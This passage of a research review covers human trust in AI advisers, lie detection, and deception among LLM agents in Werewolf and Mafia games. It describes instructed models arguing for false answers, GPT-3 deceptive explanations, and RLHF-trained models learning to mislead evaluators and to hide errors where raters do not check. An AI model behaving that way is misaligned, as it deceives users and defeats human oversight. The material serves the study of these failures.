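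People were better at resisting false advice from another person than from GPT-5. On the final question, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the correct answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their adviser was human, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 correctly judged that it was an AI.

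### Is trust lost rather than earned?

In the first conversation of an experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. After four correct answers it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. The researchers had expected people to be wary of GPT-5 at first and to rely on it more as it proved reliable. They conclude that trust in language models tends to start high and is lost rather than gained. Another experiment from 2026 also found that trust gradually fell as people received repeated misleading explanations.

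There is good evidence that trust starts high, but weaker evidence that it doesn't grow. An adviser that starts at 83% has little room to improve. The comparison was also uneven, because most of the first conversations involved a correct answer, but only half of the final ones did. In a fairer comparison that the researchers added later, a perfect record raised GPT-5's success from 74% to 90%, although the increase was less certain in another version of the analysis.

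The third experiment also suggests that people can come to trust an adviser more. Among students who talked to an always-right adviser, 67% of those with feedback accepted its final false claim, compared with 38% of those without. The running count predicts a much smaller difference, since four successes raise the expected accuracy only from 0.80 to 0.86. Feedback may also have made students trust themselves less by showing them that two of their four most confident answers were wrong. But that can't be the whole explanation, because feedback on an always-right adviser barely changed how often students followed a bare hint.

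The finding that people don't learn without feedback comes entirely from students at one American university, because everyone who took advice in the fourth experiment had feedback. The students had no financial reason to answer correctly, and they had five short conversations in a single sitting. Someone who has used an assistant for months may have noticed things that those students could not. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.5 since the experiments, and the results can't show how people would respond to newer models. The advisers also argued for whatever answer the researchers assigned, whereas most assistants make their mistakes by accident.

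### When an error comes, and how serious it is

In the running count, every error lowers trust by the same total amount, regardless of when it comes or how serious it is. People don't seem to respond this way. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested both timing and severity in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. Their 364 participants imagined being either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Each saw an AI system classify 14 images and then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5.

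Most participants saw the system make one mistake, labelling a harmless image as dangerous, while the rest saw none. The mistake was either serious or minor and came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious mistake came at the end, compared with 3.35 for a minor mistake at the end.

People deciding whether to rely on a system should consider how much harm its errors do, as well as how many it makes. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The effect of timing is harder to justify, because a system that gets 13 of 14 images right has the same accuracy whichever one it gets wrong. Some participants who saw an early mistake said that their opinion had improved as the system classified the other images correctly, which couldn't happen when the mistake came last.

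The results are less clear within each setting. A serious mistake at the end lowered trust significantly only among participants who imagined being military operators, by 0.85 points compared with seeing no mistake. The 0.55-point drop among the moderators was not significant, but each group had only about 23 people. When Freel and colleagues left out participants who saw no mistake, the combined effect of timing and severity also fell just short of significance. Findings on robots also conflict about timing. One study they discuss found that failures at the end of a task damaged trust most, while another found that serious errors did more damage at the beginning.

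Freel and colleagues measured self-reported trust, not whether people would act on the system's output. They warn that a company could arrange outputs so that a session ends well, leaving users with a better opinion of the system than its record justifies.

### Slow recovery after confident errors

Many AI systems give a confidence score with each answer, and a high score on a wrong answer can do lasting damage to users' trust. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, which predates most of the assistants used in current experiments. Participants saw 60 questions with answers and confidence scores from a simulated AI. For each question, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether the answer was correct. The questions were about invented facts, so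 participants couldn't look up the answers and had to rely mainly on the confidence score.

One group saw confidence scores that were a useful guide throughout. Another saw the system give five wrong answers with high confidence after the first ten questions, then return to normal for the remaining 45. The second group bet an average of 5 cents and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the first group. After the errors, the second group earned about 4.0 cents a question, while the first earned 5.2.

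When the system instead gave five right answers with low confidence, people's bets fell less, perhaps because people mind being misled into a losing bet more than betting too little on a winning one.

The researchers then varied the number of confident errors from one to nine. A single error had no clear effect on bets. People who saw nine judged only 72% of answers correctly up to the 40th question, but 84% after it, so they were learning to read the scores again. But their bets hardly changed, averaging 5.6 cents before that point and 5.8 cents afterwards, when people who had seen no confident errors were betting 6.8 cents.

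These bets are an imperfect measure of trust in the AI. Participants bet on their own judgement, so someone who was sure an answer was wrong would also bet a lot. Lower bets therefore mean people were less sure they could tell good answers from bad ones.

Slow recovery may be reasonable. In the running count, it takes 20 consecutive right answers to make up for five errors, and this system was right only about 70% of the time when it was working normally. But the caution reduced people's earnings once the confidence scores were useful again. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that people who use a system occasionally might get over their distrust sooner than people who answer 60 questions in one session.

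### Beliefs carried from one task to another

An assistant may be good at one task and bad at another, so a user needs to learn how far to trust it on each. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested how people do this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*. Their 240 participants worked with the same simulated assistant on three tasks, in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar checks, 60% on trip planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants either let the assistant answer or answered themselves. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

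People carried some of their opinion of the assistant from one task to the next. If their estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. The assistant's actual accuracy on the earlier task predicted the new estimate only through the estimate people held when that task ended.

Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational person would judge a system afresh on each task. That standard seems too strict, because poor work on grammar is some evidence that a system is poor in general. But trust carried over from one task to another could be misplaced. If the insurance reviewer's assistant also began to estimate the risk of fraud after months of accurate summaries, she would probably trust its first estimates more than she should.

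Distrust also spreads from one kind of question to another. In another experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia questions with mathematics questions and introduced confident errors in only one kind. Bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that kind and by about 0.5 cents on the other.

Within each task, Biswas and colleagues compared how people changed their minds with a version of the running count. They estimated how firmly each person held their starting belief by asking what the person would think if the assistant's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. People's beliefs moved in the correct direction, but only about half as far as the count implied. For a person who starts with eight successes and two failures, four errors would lower the expected accuracy to about 0.69 instead of 0.57. Some of this shortfall may come from the measurement, since people who answered the hypothetical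 questions carelessly would appear to learn more slowly than they did.

People let the assistant answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they were confident in themselves. People with more general trust in automation also started with higher estimates of the assistant's accuracy, by about 8 points for each extra point on a five-point trust scale.

### Feedback at work

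Everyone in these last three tasks learned the correct answer immediately, which rarely happens at work. Jones and colleagues note that the results of financial or career advice may come late and depend on many other things, and that some questions never get a definite answer. Biswas and colleagues point to exceptions, such as a programmer who runs the assistant's code and sees whether it works.

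The insurance reviewer can get feedback by opening the claim file. If she stops opening files, her trust will tend to stay where it was.

Partial feedback could also mislead her. In her first week, she flagged 125 summaries, of which 95 were sound. If her colleagues told her only the result of every flag, she would learn that about three-quarters of her flags were wrong, but not that she had passed 20 misleading summaries. She might reasonably conclude that she was too suspicious and start to flag less, which would make her miss even more misleading summaries. Random checks would also give her feedback on the summaries she was inclined to pass.

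## Can people tell deception from honest error?

Feedback can show a reviewer that an assistant was wrong but not why. The assistant may have misread the file, or someone may have instructed or trained it in a way that favours the mistake. People have trouble recognising even each other's lies, and the limited evidence on AI systems suggests that people seldom know whether an assistant is mistaken or has instructions to mislead them.

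### Lies between people

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 studies in which a total of 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. The judges had no special training or equipment, such as a polygraph. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the true statements.

These people caught 47% of the lies and mistook 39% of the truths for lies. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.2, compared with about 0.6 for the people in Shaw and Nave's experiment who had to spot a chatbot's wrong answers. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* points out that the 54% accuracy is reliably above chance, and Bond and DePaulo call the advantage nontrivial compared with how much people's scores differ from one another. This advantage is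 still of little help in deciding whether a particular speaker is lying.

People may be bad at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because there are few right ones to find. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) set out to test both explanations. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* supports the second, since decades of research have identified no reliable non-verbal sign of lying. People still form strong impressions. In the 2011 analysis, they tended to think a speaker was lying when the speaker seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). Incompetence is ordinarily a reason to suspect an honest mistake, so people seem to confuse error with deception. A fluent AI assistant rarely seems incompetent, so this habit could make people less likely to suspect it of deception.

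### Honest until something seems wrong

Timothy Levine's truth-default theory offers a reason why people miss more than half of the lies. According to the theory, people assume others are honest and don't consider whether they are lying until something makes them suspicious. *In their own words*, a study of fraud victims, calls this assumption sensible because most people tell the truth most of the time.

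The advantage of trusting people doesn't show in the experiments, because about half of the statements in them are lies. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 statements were lies and people judged them as they did in the experiments. They would call 394 statements lies, but only about 24 of those would actually be lies. They would judge about 60% of all the statements correctly, while someone who believed everything would judge 95% correctly. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), which reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data from the perspective of truth-default theory, focuses partly on the implications of using equal proportions of lies and truths.

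Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues think people are harder to fool than the theory suggests. They argue that people look for reasons to doubt a message while they are still working out what it means, which they call epistemic vigilance. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) cites Mercier's evidence that attempts at mass persuasion, such as propaganda and advertising, have mostly failed. Part of this checking seems to be automatic. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) describes research in which readers slowed down at claims that contradicted what they knew, even when the task required them to ignore the contradiction.

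The lie-detection experiments leave out much of the information that people would normally use. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which the judge already knew the speaker, and someone who meets a stranger briefly can't consider the stranger's past behaviour or ask anyone else about it. The 54% therefore measures how well people judge a stranger's words and manner, not how long a dishonest colleague could keep fooling them.

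Levine's and Sperber's theories make similar predictions about a source that gives no reason for doubt. As Maynard explains, vigilance is a search for reasons to distrust a message, so people provisionally accept the message if they find none. For AI, the important question is whether a deceptive output contains anything that would make its reader suspicious.

### The cues an AI system lacks

According to Maynard, people consider whether a source is competent, has their interests at heart and has been reliable before. They also notice hesitation and hedging, think about what is at stake, and compare the message with what they already know.

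Several of these cues are weaker evidence when the source is a language model. A person who explains a complicated subject without hesitating has usually thought about it, but a model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals". The model's fluency is real, but it isn't evidence of understanding the way a person's would be. The same is true of an assistant's friendliness, because a model, unlike a person, can be friendly with almost no effort.

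People also often doubt a speaker who has something to gain. The insurance reviewer would read a claimant's account of an accident carefully because the claimant wants the money. The assistant has no visible stake in the claim, so she may not see it as being on anyone's side, even though the company that deployed it has its own interests.

The assistant also has nothing to lose if a reviewer catches it deceiving her, whereas a colleague who lied to her would risk his job and her goodwill. A developer may lose customers if its system misleads people, but only if someone finds the false outputs and traces them to how it built the system, which one reviewer working alone is unlikely to do.

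Reputation still helps somewhat, because many people use the same model and can publish the errors they find. But the same model can behave differently for different customers, as GPT-4.5 did when Jones and colleagues changed its hidden instructions.

Readers can also still compare a claim with what they know. Kubsch treats this as central to vigilance towards AI, and distinguishes noticing a contradiction from acting on it. A reader may notice something odd but ignore it because the prose sounds confident. The comparison helps least with questions readers can't answer themselves, which are the ones they most often need to ask.

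Maynard offers all this as a hypothesis. He also points out that scepticism is partly learned. People learn to distrust advertisements, so they may also learn which features of AI outputs to discount, if there are patterns to learn.

### Ratings of an adviser's motives

In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students had five conversations with the adviser, with feedback. Each student then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that the adviser had made errors or had incorrect information, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer.

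| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Mistaken | Instructed to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Right half of the time | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Always wrong | 5.7 | 5.9 |

Students gave higher ratings on both scales when the adviser's record was worse, but they didn't favour either explanation. In fact, GPT-4.5 could have answered the questions correctly if not for its instructions. Jones and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling ignorance from malice.

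The ratings don't fully support that conclusion, because both explanations could be true of the same adviser. An adviser instructed to argue for a wrong answer also gives incorrect information, so a student who understood exactly what was happening could have agreed with both. The consent form had also warned students that the study involved some deception, which may be why they rated even the always-right adviser slightly above the middle of the scale for having instructions to mislead.

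The always-wrong adviser's record contained a clue that it wasn't just guessing. An honest adviser guessing on two-choice questions would get four in a row wrong only once in 16 times. An adviser that is wrong more often than chance probably either knows the answers or has a consistent misconception. Students could reasonably have suspected a misconception, because the researchers had chosen questions that many people get wrong.

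The results without feedback are inconsistent. In the second experiment, students thought the always-wrong adviser was less likely to be mistaken than the one that was right half the time (4.1 against 4.9), and their ratings of deception didn't differ significantly. In the third, students without feedback rated the always-wrong adviser as more deceptive than the always-right one, although they didn't notice that it made more errors. Some may have sensed something was wrong with its arguments, but they still followed it about as often as the always-right one.

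People may be better at resisting a lie than an honest mistake when the adviser is human. In the fourth experiment, human advisers who argued for a wrong answer in the final conversation succeeded 43% of the time if they had originally chosen that answer, but only 26% of the time if they had originally chosen the right one. The listeners may have detected the lie, or the advisers may have argued half-heartedly. The difference is uncertain because there were only 123 final conversations with human advisers, divided among four combinations of true or false and sincere or insincere. Jones and colleagues couldn't make this comparison for the language models, because the false answers were also the ones the models wouldn't have given on their own.

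Misleading statements are hard to identify, even for researchers who study the transcripts. When two members of the team independently labelled a sample of conversations, they agreed least on which statements were technically true but misleading. Their agreement on these was 0.36, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Explanations for false claims

Many assistants give reasons for their answers. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, found that these reasons could make false answers harder to notice. In their experiment, 1,192 people each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict and could change their rating. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

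Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation. The researchers generated the explanations by asking GPT-3, an early language model, to complete a sentence such as "This is FALSE because...". They filtered the explanations for relevance and coherence because they wanted to test deceptive ones at their best.

Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations did. Deceptive explanations also increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than wrong verdicts without an explanation did. A tendency to reflect before answering didn't necessarily protect people, nor did their level of trust in AI.

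People were less persuaded by logically invalid explanations, where the verdict wouldn't follow even if the explanation were true. Suppose the insurance assistant wrote that a policy didn't cover flood damage because the claimant had moved house last year. The reviewer could reject that argument without opening the file. But if the assistant wrote that the policy lapsed on 1 May and the accident happened on 8 May, the argument would be valid, and she would have to open the file to discover that the first date was wrong. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments, which would help with the first example but not the second.

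Participants judged the statements rather than the AI's honesty, so the study measures how far people follow deceptive explanations but not whether they recognise them. If many participants were already leaning towards the right answer, deceptive explanations may have had more opportunity than honest ones to change their minds.

One of the paper's examples also seems to be mislabeled. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so anyone who believed the explanation would have learned something true. One faulty trivia item wouldn't account for the results on headlines, but it suggests the answer key wasn't entirely reliable.

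### Deception that nobody intended

A developer can unintentionally train a system to mislead people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. If raters miss an error, a convincing wrong answer can earn as much reward as a correct one.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models for human approval on question-answering and programming tasks. The training made evaluators more likely to approve wrong outputs, but didn't make the outputs more accurate. The wrong outputs count as deceptive even though nobody had told the models to mislead.

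For comparison, the researchers also trained the model with rewards only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Its outputs became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, this training did not reward good explanations, so evaluators often found the model's explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure". A reviewer who judged the two models by how convincing they were could easily have preferred the less accurate one.

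That experiment shows what training for approval can do, but not how often current assistants mislead people as a result. More recently, Jones and colleagues studied models instructed to argue for a false answer. On the same questions, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of these conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5, while both made false statements in nearly all of them. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5, so a user who had learned to be wary of flattery would have had less warning with GPT-5.

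### What users call deceptive

Ordinary users apply the word "deceptive" to a wide range of faults. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States. The "banal deception" of the title means false beliefs that arise from how people use a technology, without any intention on the technology's part. The deceptive responses that users reported most often were oversimplification (54%), outdated information (47%) and factual inaccuracies (40%). Fewer reported misleading implications (27%) or fabricated stories (16%).

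These figures don't show how common deception is, because the researchers selected people who said they had encountered deceptive responses. The researchers also supplied the categories, so users may have ticked "outdated information" without thinking of it as deception. Most of these faults are better described as misleading or wrong than as deceptive.

The researchers also interviewed 12 of the users in early 2024. Nine said that ChatGPT doesn't deceive people intentionally, mostly because it isn't conscious. One said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." Jones and colleagues' students, who had read a warning about deception, were much more willing to consider that someone had instructed the adviser to mislead them. People's judgement of an AI's motives may therefore depend more on what they expect than on what it writes.

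One interviewee accepted that people could train an AI system to spread misleading information, but didn't think ChatGPT was such a system. The interviewees found some outputs hard to judge, especially those that mixed truth with error. One had asked for a list of leading marketing experts and received both real and invented names.

### What a track record can't show

The cause of an error affects how much a reviewer can learn from the outputs she has checked. Suppose 80% of the claim files are short and easy to check. The other 20% include long policies that take an hour to read, so she never checks them. She checks 300 summaries of short files and finds three errors. The table shows two assistants that would be expected to produce this result.

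| | Errors unrelated to file length | Errors concentrated in long files |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on short files | 1% | 1% |
| Error rate on long files | 1% | 20% |
| Expected errors in 300 checks of short files | 3 | 3 |
| Errors in every 1,000 summaries | 10 | 48 |

The second assistant makes almost five times as many errors, but the reviewer can't distinguish it from the first using these checks. Checking another 3,000 short files wouldn't help, because the expected number of errors in those files is the same for both assistants. The running count used earlier to describe how people learn to trust an adviser has the same weakness, since it treats every past answer as equally good evidence about the next one.

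Honest errors can be selective too. A model may make more mistakes on long policies simply because they are harder to read, and the reviewer can allow for that if she knows which files are difficult. Training for approval can concentrate errors in less obvious places. The model learns to avoid the kinds of error that raters catch, because making them loses reward, but training does nothing to remove the kinds that raters always miss. The model could have an excellent record on everything that people check while still making the errors they overlook.

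Someone could also build up a good record in order to exploit it. Nearly all the students in Jones and colleagues' study accepted the first false answer from the adviser with a perfect record.

Random checks avoid this problem if the reviewer checks every chosen summary thoroughly, including those that take an hour. If she found no errors in 300 summaries, she could be fairly confident that the error rate was below 1%, because at a 1% rate she would have only about a 5% chance of finding none. But she could still miss rare deception. If the assistant misled her only about the largest claims, and these made up one summary in 1,000, her sample would have a 74% chance of including none of them. She would do better to check all of the largest claims as well.

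She can also look for a pattern in the errors she finds. If ten errors were independent and equally likely to favour the insurer or the claimant, all ten would favour the insurer only about once in 1,000 times. Such a pattern would strongly suggest a bias but would not show its cause. The assistant might be misreading the same clause every time. Someone would have to examine its instructions and training to find the cause.

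### When only the error matters

The reason for an error makes no difference to most of the reviewer's decisions. If a summary wrongly states that a policy lapsed, the claimant suffers the same harm and the reviewer makes the same correction whether the assistant misread a date or learned to favour the insurer. Guessing the reason would take time and might make her less accurate. If deception is rare and people recognise deceptive outputs no better than they recognise lies, most of their accusations will be wrong.

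Many people already decide what to check without considering the AI's motives. Nine of the users Zhan and colleagues interviewed decided based on the task's importance. In the insurance office, that approach would protect claimants from both accidental and deceptive errors.

Jones and colleagues worry that people won't be cautious enough with a system that is working against them if they think its errors are innocent. Their experiments didn't test this, but students who were unsure of the always-wrong adviser's motives still relied on it less than on a good adviser once they had feedback.

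The case for ignoring motives is weaker when the outputs the reviewer has checked may differ from those she hasn't. This matters especially to her employer, the insurer, which has to decide how to use the assistant. If a sample shows that the assistant makes accidental errors with long policies, the insurer can have people summarise those policies and keep using the assistant for the rest. If the assistant's training rewarded errors that reviewers missed, the insurer would also need to recheck summaries that reviewers had passed, including the kinds in which they had never found an error.

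## How are suspicion and detection measured among several agents?

A reviewer who works with several AI agents has to notice an error and work out which agent caused it. Suppose the insurer replaces its assistant with four agents. One extracts dates and sums from the claim file, one checks them against the policy, one looks for signs of fraud, and one writes the summary. If the summary gives the wrong accident date, the last agent may have copied the error from the first. A reviewer who flags the summary has caught the error but may suspect the wrong agent.

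The agents may also comment on one another. If the fraud agent reports that the policy agent has misread a clause, at least one of them is wrong, so the report is evidence about both. Agreement can also mislead the user. Four agents that give the same date may have copied it from one another, or may share a weakness, as the two models in Shi and colleagues' study often did.

### Hidden-role games

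Researchers mostly study suspicion and detection among several agents through games in which a few players secretly work against the rest. Werewolf and Mafia are versions of the same game. The werewolves (or mafia) know one another, but the other players, the villagers, don't know who they are. Each night the werewolves eliminate someone. Each day the survivors discuss who the werewolves might be and vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win if they remove every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they are at least as numerous as the villagers. Some versions add special roles, such as a seer, who learns one player's role each night.

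The game Among Us adds physical action. Crewmates do tasks while impostors try to kill them unseen, and everyone talks in meetings. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a 3D version for AI agents and identified 23 kinds of deception, which a language model then labelled in the game logs. The clearest difference between winning and losing models was how much their impostors behaved like ordinary crewmates, for example by pretending to do a task, and an observer reading only the conversations would miss this.

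Researchers like these games because they assign the roles and so know who has a reason to deceive. But the roles don't show which statements are false, because a werewolf can tell the truth and a villager can say something false by mistake.

### What an accusation is worth

Suppose an observer watches four players, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev, and knows that exactly one is a deceiver. Without other evidence, she gives each a 25% chance of being the deceiver. Ben then accuses Ana. Assume that an honest player names the deceiver half of the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time, while the deceiver names one of the other three at random. The chance that Ben would name Ana is 1/2 if Ana is the deceiver, 1/3 if Ben is, and 1/4 if Cleo or Dev is. To update her suspicion of each player, the observer divides that player's number by the total for all four players.

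| Player | At the start | After Ben accuses Ana | After Cleo independently accuses Ana too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 25% | 37.5% | 52% |
| Ben | 25% | 25% | 17% |
| Cleo | 25% | 19% | 17% |
| Dev | 25% | 19% | 13% |

Ben's accusation raises suspicion of Ana but leaves suspicion of Ben unchanged, because he was equally likely to accuse her whether he was a deceiver or an honest player. Cleo's accusation raises suspicion of Ana much further if Cleo reached her own conclusion, but if she only repeated what Ben said, suspicion of Ana should stay at 37.5%.

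### Votes against chance

The simplest measure is how often an observer correctly names a deceptive player, compared with random guessing. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, used it to compare AI and human deception in Mafia. They ran 35 games between agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, each with two mafia among ten players, and took 28 games between people from an earlier dataset. Another language model, GPT-4 Turbo, read each transcript up to the end of a given day, with the roles removed, and named two suspects.

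If two of ten players are mafia, someone who picks two players at random has a 38% chance (1 − 8/10 × 7/9) of finding at least one of them and a 1 in 45 chance of finding both. The human games varied in size, so their chance rates differ slightly.

| | AI games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Detector named at least one mafia member | 52% | 59% |
| Expected by chance | 38% | 40% |
| Detector named both | 8% | 13% |
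| Expected by chance | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that the AI players deceived better than people, but the evidence is weak. The gap between 52% and 59% is smaller than one standard error even if you treat all 198 partial transcripts as independent, which they aren't, because about three came from each game. In the few games that lasted until the fourth day, the detector did better on the AI games (seven of nine) than on the human ones (five of eight).

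The two sets of transcripts also differ greatly in length. AI players wrote about 110 words a message and people wrote about six, and an AI game contained roughly 70 times as much text as a human one. Kao and colleagues argue that length didn't overwhelm the detector, because its guesses improved as it read more days. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how well the detector would do if the AI players wrote as briefly as people, or whether a human reader would find the AI players harder to catch.

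### A suspicion score for each player

A vote does not show how sure the observer was. If she instead gives the probability that each player is the deceiver in every round, a researcher can score her with the Brier score. For each player, the researcher subtracts the probability from 1 if the player is the deceiver and from 0 if not, then squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares, so zero is perfect and higher scores are worse.

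Suppose Ana is the deceiver. The table shows three possible observers.

| Observer | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects everyone equally | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Leans towards Ana | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Is nearly sure it is Ben | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.63 |

The second observer's score is 0.45² + 3 × 0.15², or 0.27. The third observer scores more than twice as badly as the one who knows nothing, because she is penalized both for accusing Ben and for clearing Ana. In a vote count, she would count the same as any other observer who chose the wrong player.

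The score also rewards observers for reporting what they really believe. If the second observer's probabilities are right, she can expect to average 0.63 over many such games. If she instead exaggerated by putting 100% on her main suspect each time, she would score 0 in 55% of games and 2 in the other 45%, for a worse average of 0.90.

### Labels for each statement

Suspicion of a player doesn't show which of the player's statements caused it. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) therefore collected labels for each statement in games of Werewolf between language models. Eight models played each game as four villagers, two werewolves, a seer and a doctor. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and this label served as the answer key. Every other player recorded whether the statement seemed deceptive and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 1.

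From the counts Agarwal and colleagues report, listeners flagged 57% of the deceptive statements and 44% of the honest ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.3. This is slightly higher than the 0.2 for people judging strangers' lies. Agarwal and colleagues emphasise that 71% to 73% of the flags were correct, but flags placed at random would be correct about as often, because about 72% of the judged statements were deceptive by the speakers' labels.

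The suspicion scores were also poor. Their average Brier score per statement was between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the speaker's role, which is worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 0.5 every time. Deceptive statements received higher suspicion than honest ones in about 55% to 58% of comparisons, where chance is 50%.

The self-reported labels used to score detection are doubtful. Models playing villagers labelled 71% of their own statements as deceptive, almost as many as those playing werewolves did (76%), although ordinary villagers have no secret role to protect. The models seem to have counted ordinary caution as deception. The reported figures are also inconsistent. The abstract describes 7,320 statements from 100 games, but the table of results by role covers only 324, which matches ten games at the reported average of 32.4 statements per game. The reported overall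 accuracy is 52%, but the accuracy calculated from the counts is 57%.

### Change in belief after a message

Asking about an observer's suspicions before and after a message shows how much the message influenced the observer. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* with 1,224 messages from Werewolf games between AI agents. In each message, one player accused another or voiced a suspicion. The observers were 40 configurations of open-weight language models (models that anyone can download), each reading the game from a villager's point of view.

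Before reading the message, the model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). After reading it, the model reported how much its suspicion of each had changed, also from −3 to +3. The table shows the average changes, where a positive number means more suspicion.

| Prior view of the accuser | Accuser's real team | Change for the accused | Change for the accuser |
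|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Village | +0.94 | −0.51 |
| Trusted | Wolves | +0.96 | −0.52 |
| Distrusted | Village | +0.33 | −0.56 |
| Distrusted | Wolves | +0.14 | −0.14 |

Yang and colleagues stress that models believed a trusted accuser equally whether the accuser was a villager or a wolf. This is less damning than it sounds, because a model that has already made the mistake of trusting a wolf as a villager has no reason to treat the two differently.

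Models became less suspicious of players who made accusations, even players they already distrusted. In the example with Ben and Ana, the accuser's position didn't change. Lower suspicion would make sense only if honest players were more likely than wolves to make such accusations, but wolves have an obvious reason to accuse villagers. Models with at least 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) handled distrusted wolves better. Their suspicion of the accuser rose by 0.47, and their suspicion of the accused fell slightly.

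Each model saw its earlier rating when it reported the change, which could have anchored its answer. The tests also left out the leading closed models, such as GPT and Claude, and included no people.

### Speed and false accusations

An observer who identifies a deceiver early can prevent more harm, so researchers could also measure the time to the first correct suspicion. This time is hard to interpret without a count of false accusations, because an observer can name the deceiver quickly without using any evidence. If she accuses a different one of the four players each round, she will name the deceiver by the fourth round at the latest, and after 2.5 rounds on average, but she will first accuse an average of 1.5 innocent players. Researchers also need a rule for games in which the observer never suspects the deceiver, because leaving those games out would make her look faster than she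 is.

Agarwal and colleagues report that average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% over a game, while suspicion of villagers stayed near 45%. The gap became clear by the third round. But players drop out as the game goes on, so the later averages come from fewer players and longer games.

They also updated each suspicion score by adding 70% of the newest rating to 30% of the previous score. Suppose a listener's suspicion score for a player is 0.20. If the listener rates her next statement at 0.90, the score rises to 0.69. If the listener rates the following statement at 0.20, it falls to 0.35. Everything before the last two statements counts for only 9% of the score, so a careful liar could remove most of the suspicion against her within a few statements.

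Honest players also attracted a lot of suspicion. Averaged over all statements, suspicion was highest for the doctor, at 61%, followed by the seer at 55% and the werewolves at 53%. (Another passage in the paper conflicts with this, putting suspicion of the doctor at about 45% throughout.) Agarwal and colleagues suggest that doctors and seers look suspicious because they withhold information. In the insurance office, an agent that left out confidential medical details for good reason might look deceptive in the same way.

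### Signs of lying in the words

Another approach is to look for signs of deception in language. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, analysed 5,404 public statements by 12 models in 150 games of Chinese Werewolf. They mainly compared ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers, because players with special roles talk about different things. They did not check whether individual statements were true.

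Wolves used slightly more words that express certainty than villagers did, and slightly more that express doubt. The clearest apparent difference, in emotional language, came almost entirely from one word, *tai* ("too"), and disappeared when the researchers removed that word from their list. A wolf can use *tai* without showing emotion, for example when it argues that two matching reports are "too much of a coincidence."

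Three people then rated 392 statements on six kinds of behaviour without knowing the speakers' roles. On a scale from 0 to 3, they rated wolves 0.42 points higher for defending themselves at excessive length and 0.32 points higher for presenting themselves as reliable. They also rated wolves as more emotional and more self-focused. But the raters did not try to identify who was lying.

Five language models tried to guess the speaker's side from a single statement, after seeing two labelled examples from each side. Half of the statements came from wolves, and the models were right 61% to 70% of the time. This may not mean that they could recognise deception, because simpler text classifiers could distinguish honest players with special roles from ordinary villagers with 90% accuracy, although both groups were on the same side. Cui and colleagues conclude that a classifier can score well by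 recognising how a role normally talks.

### People among AI players

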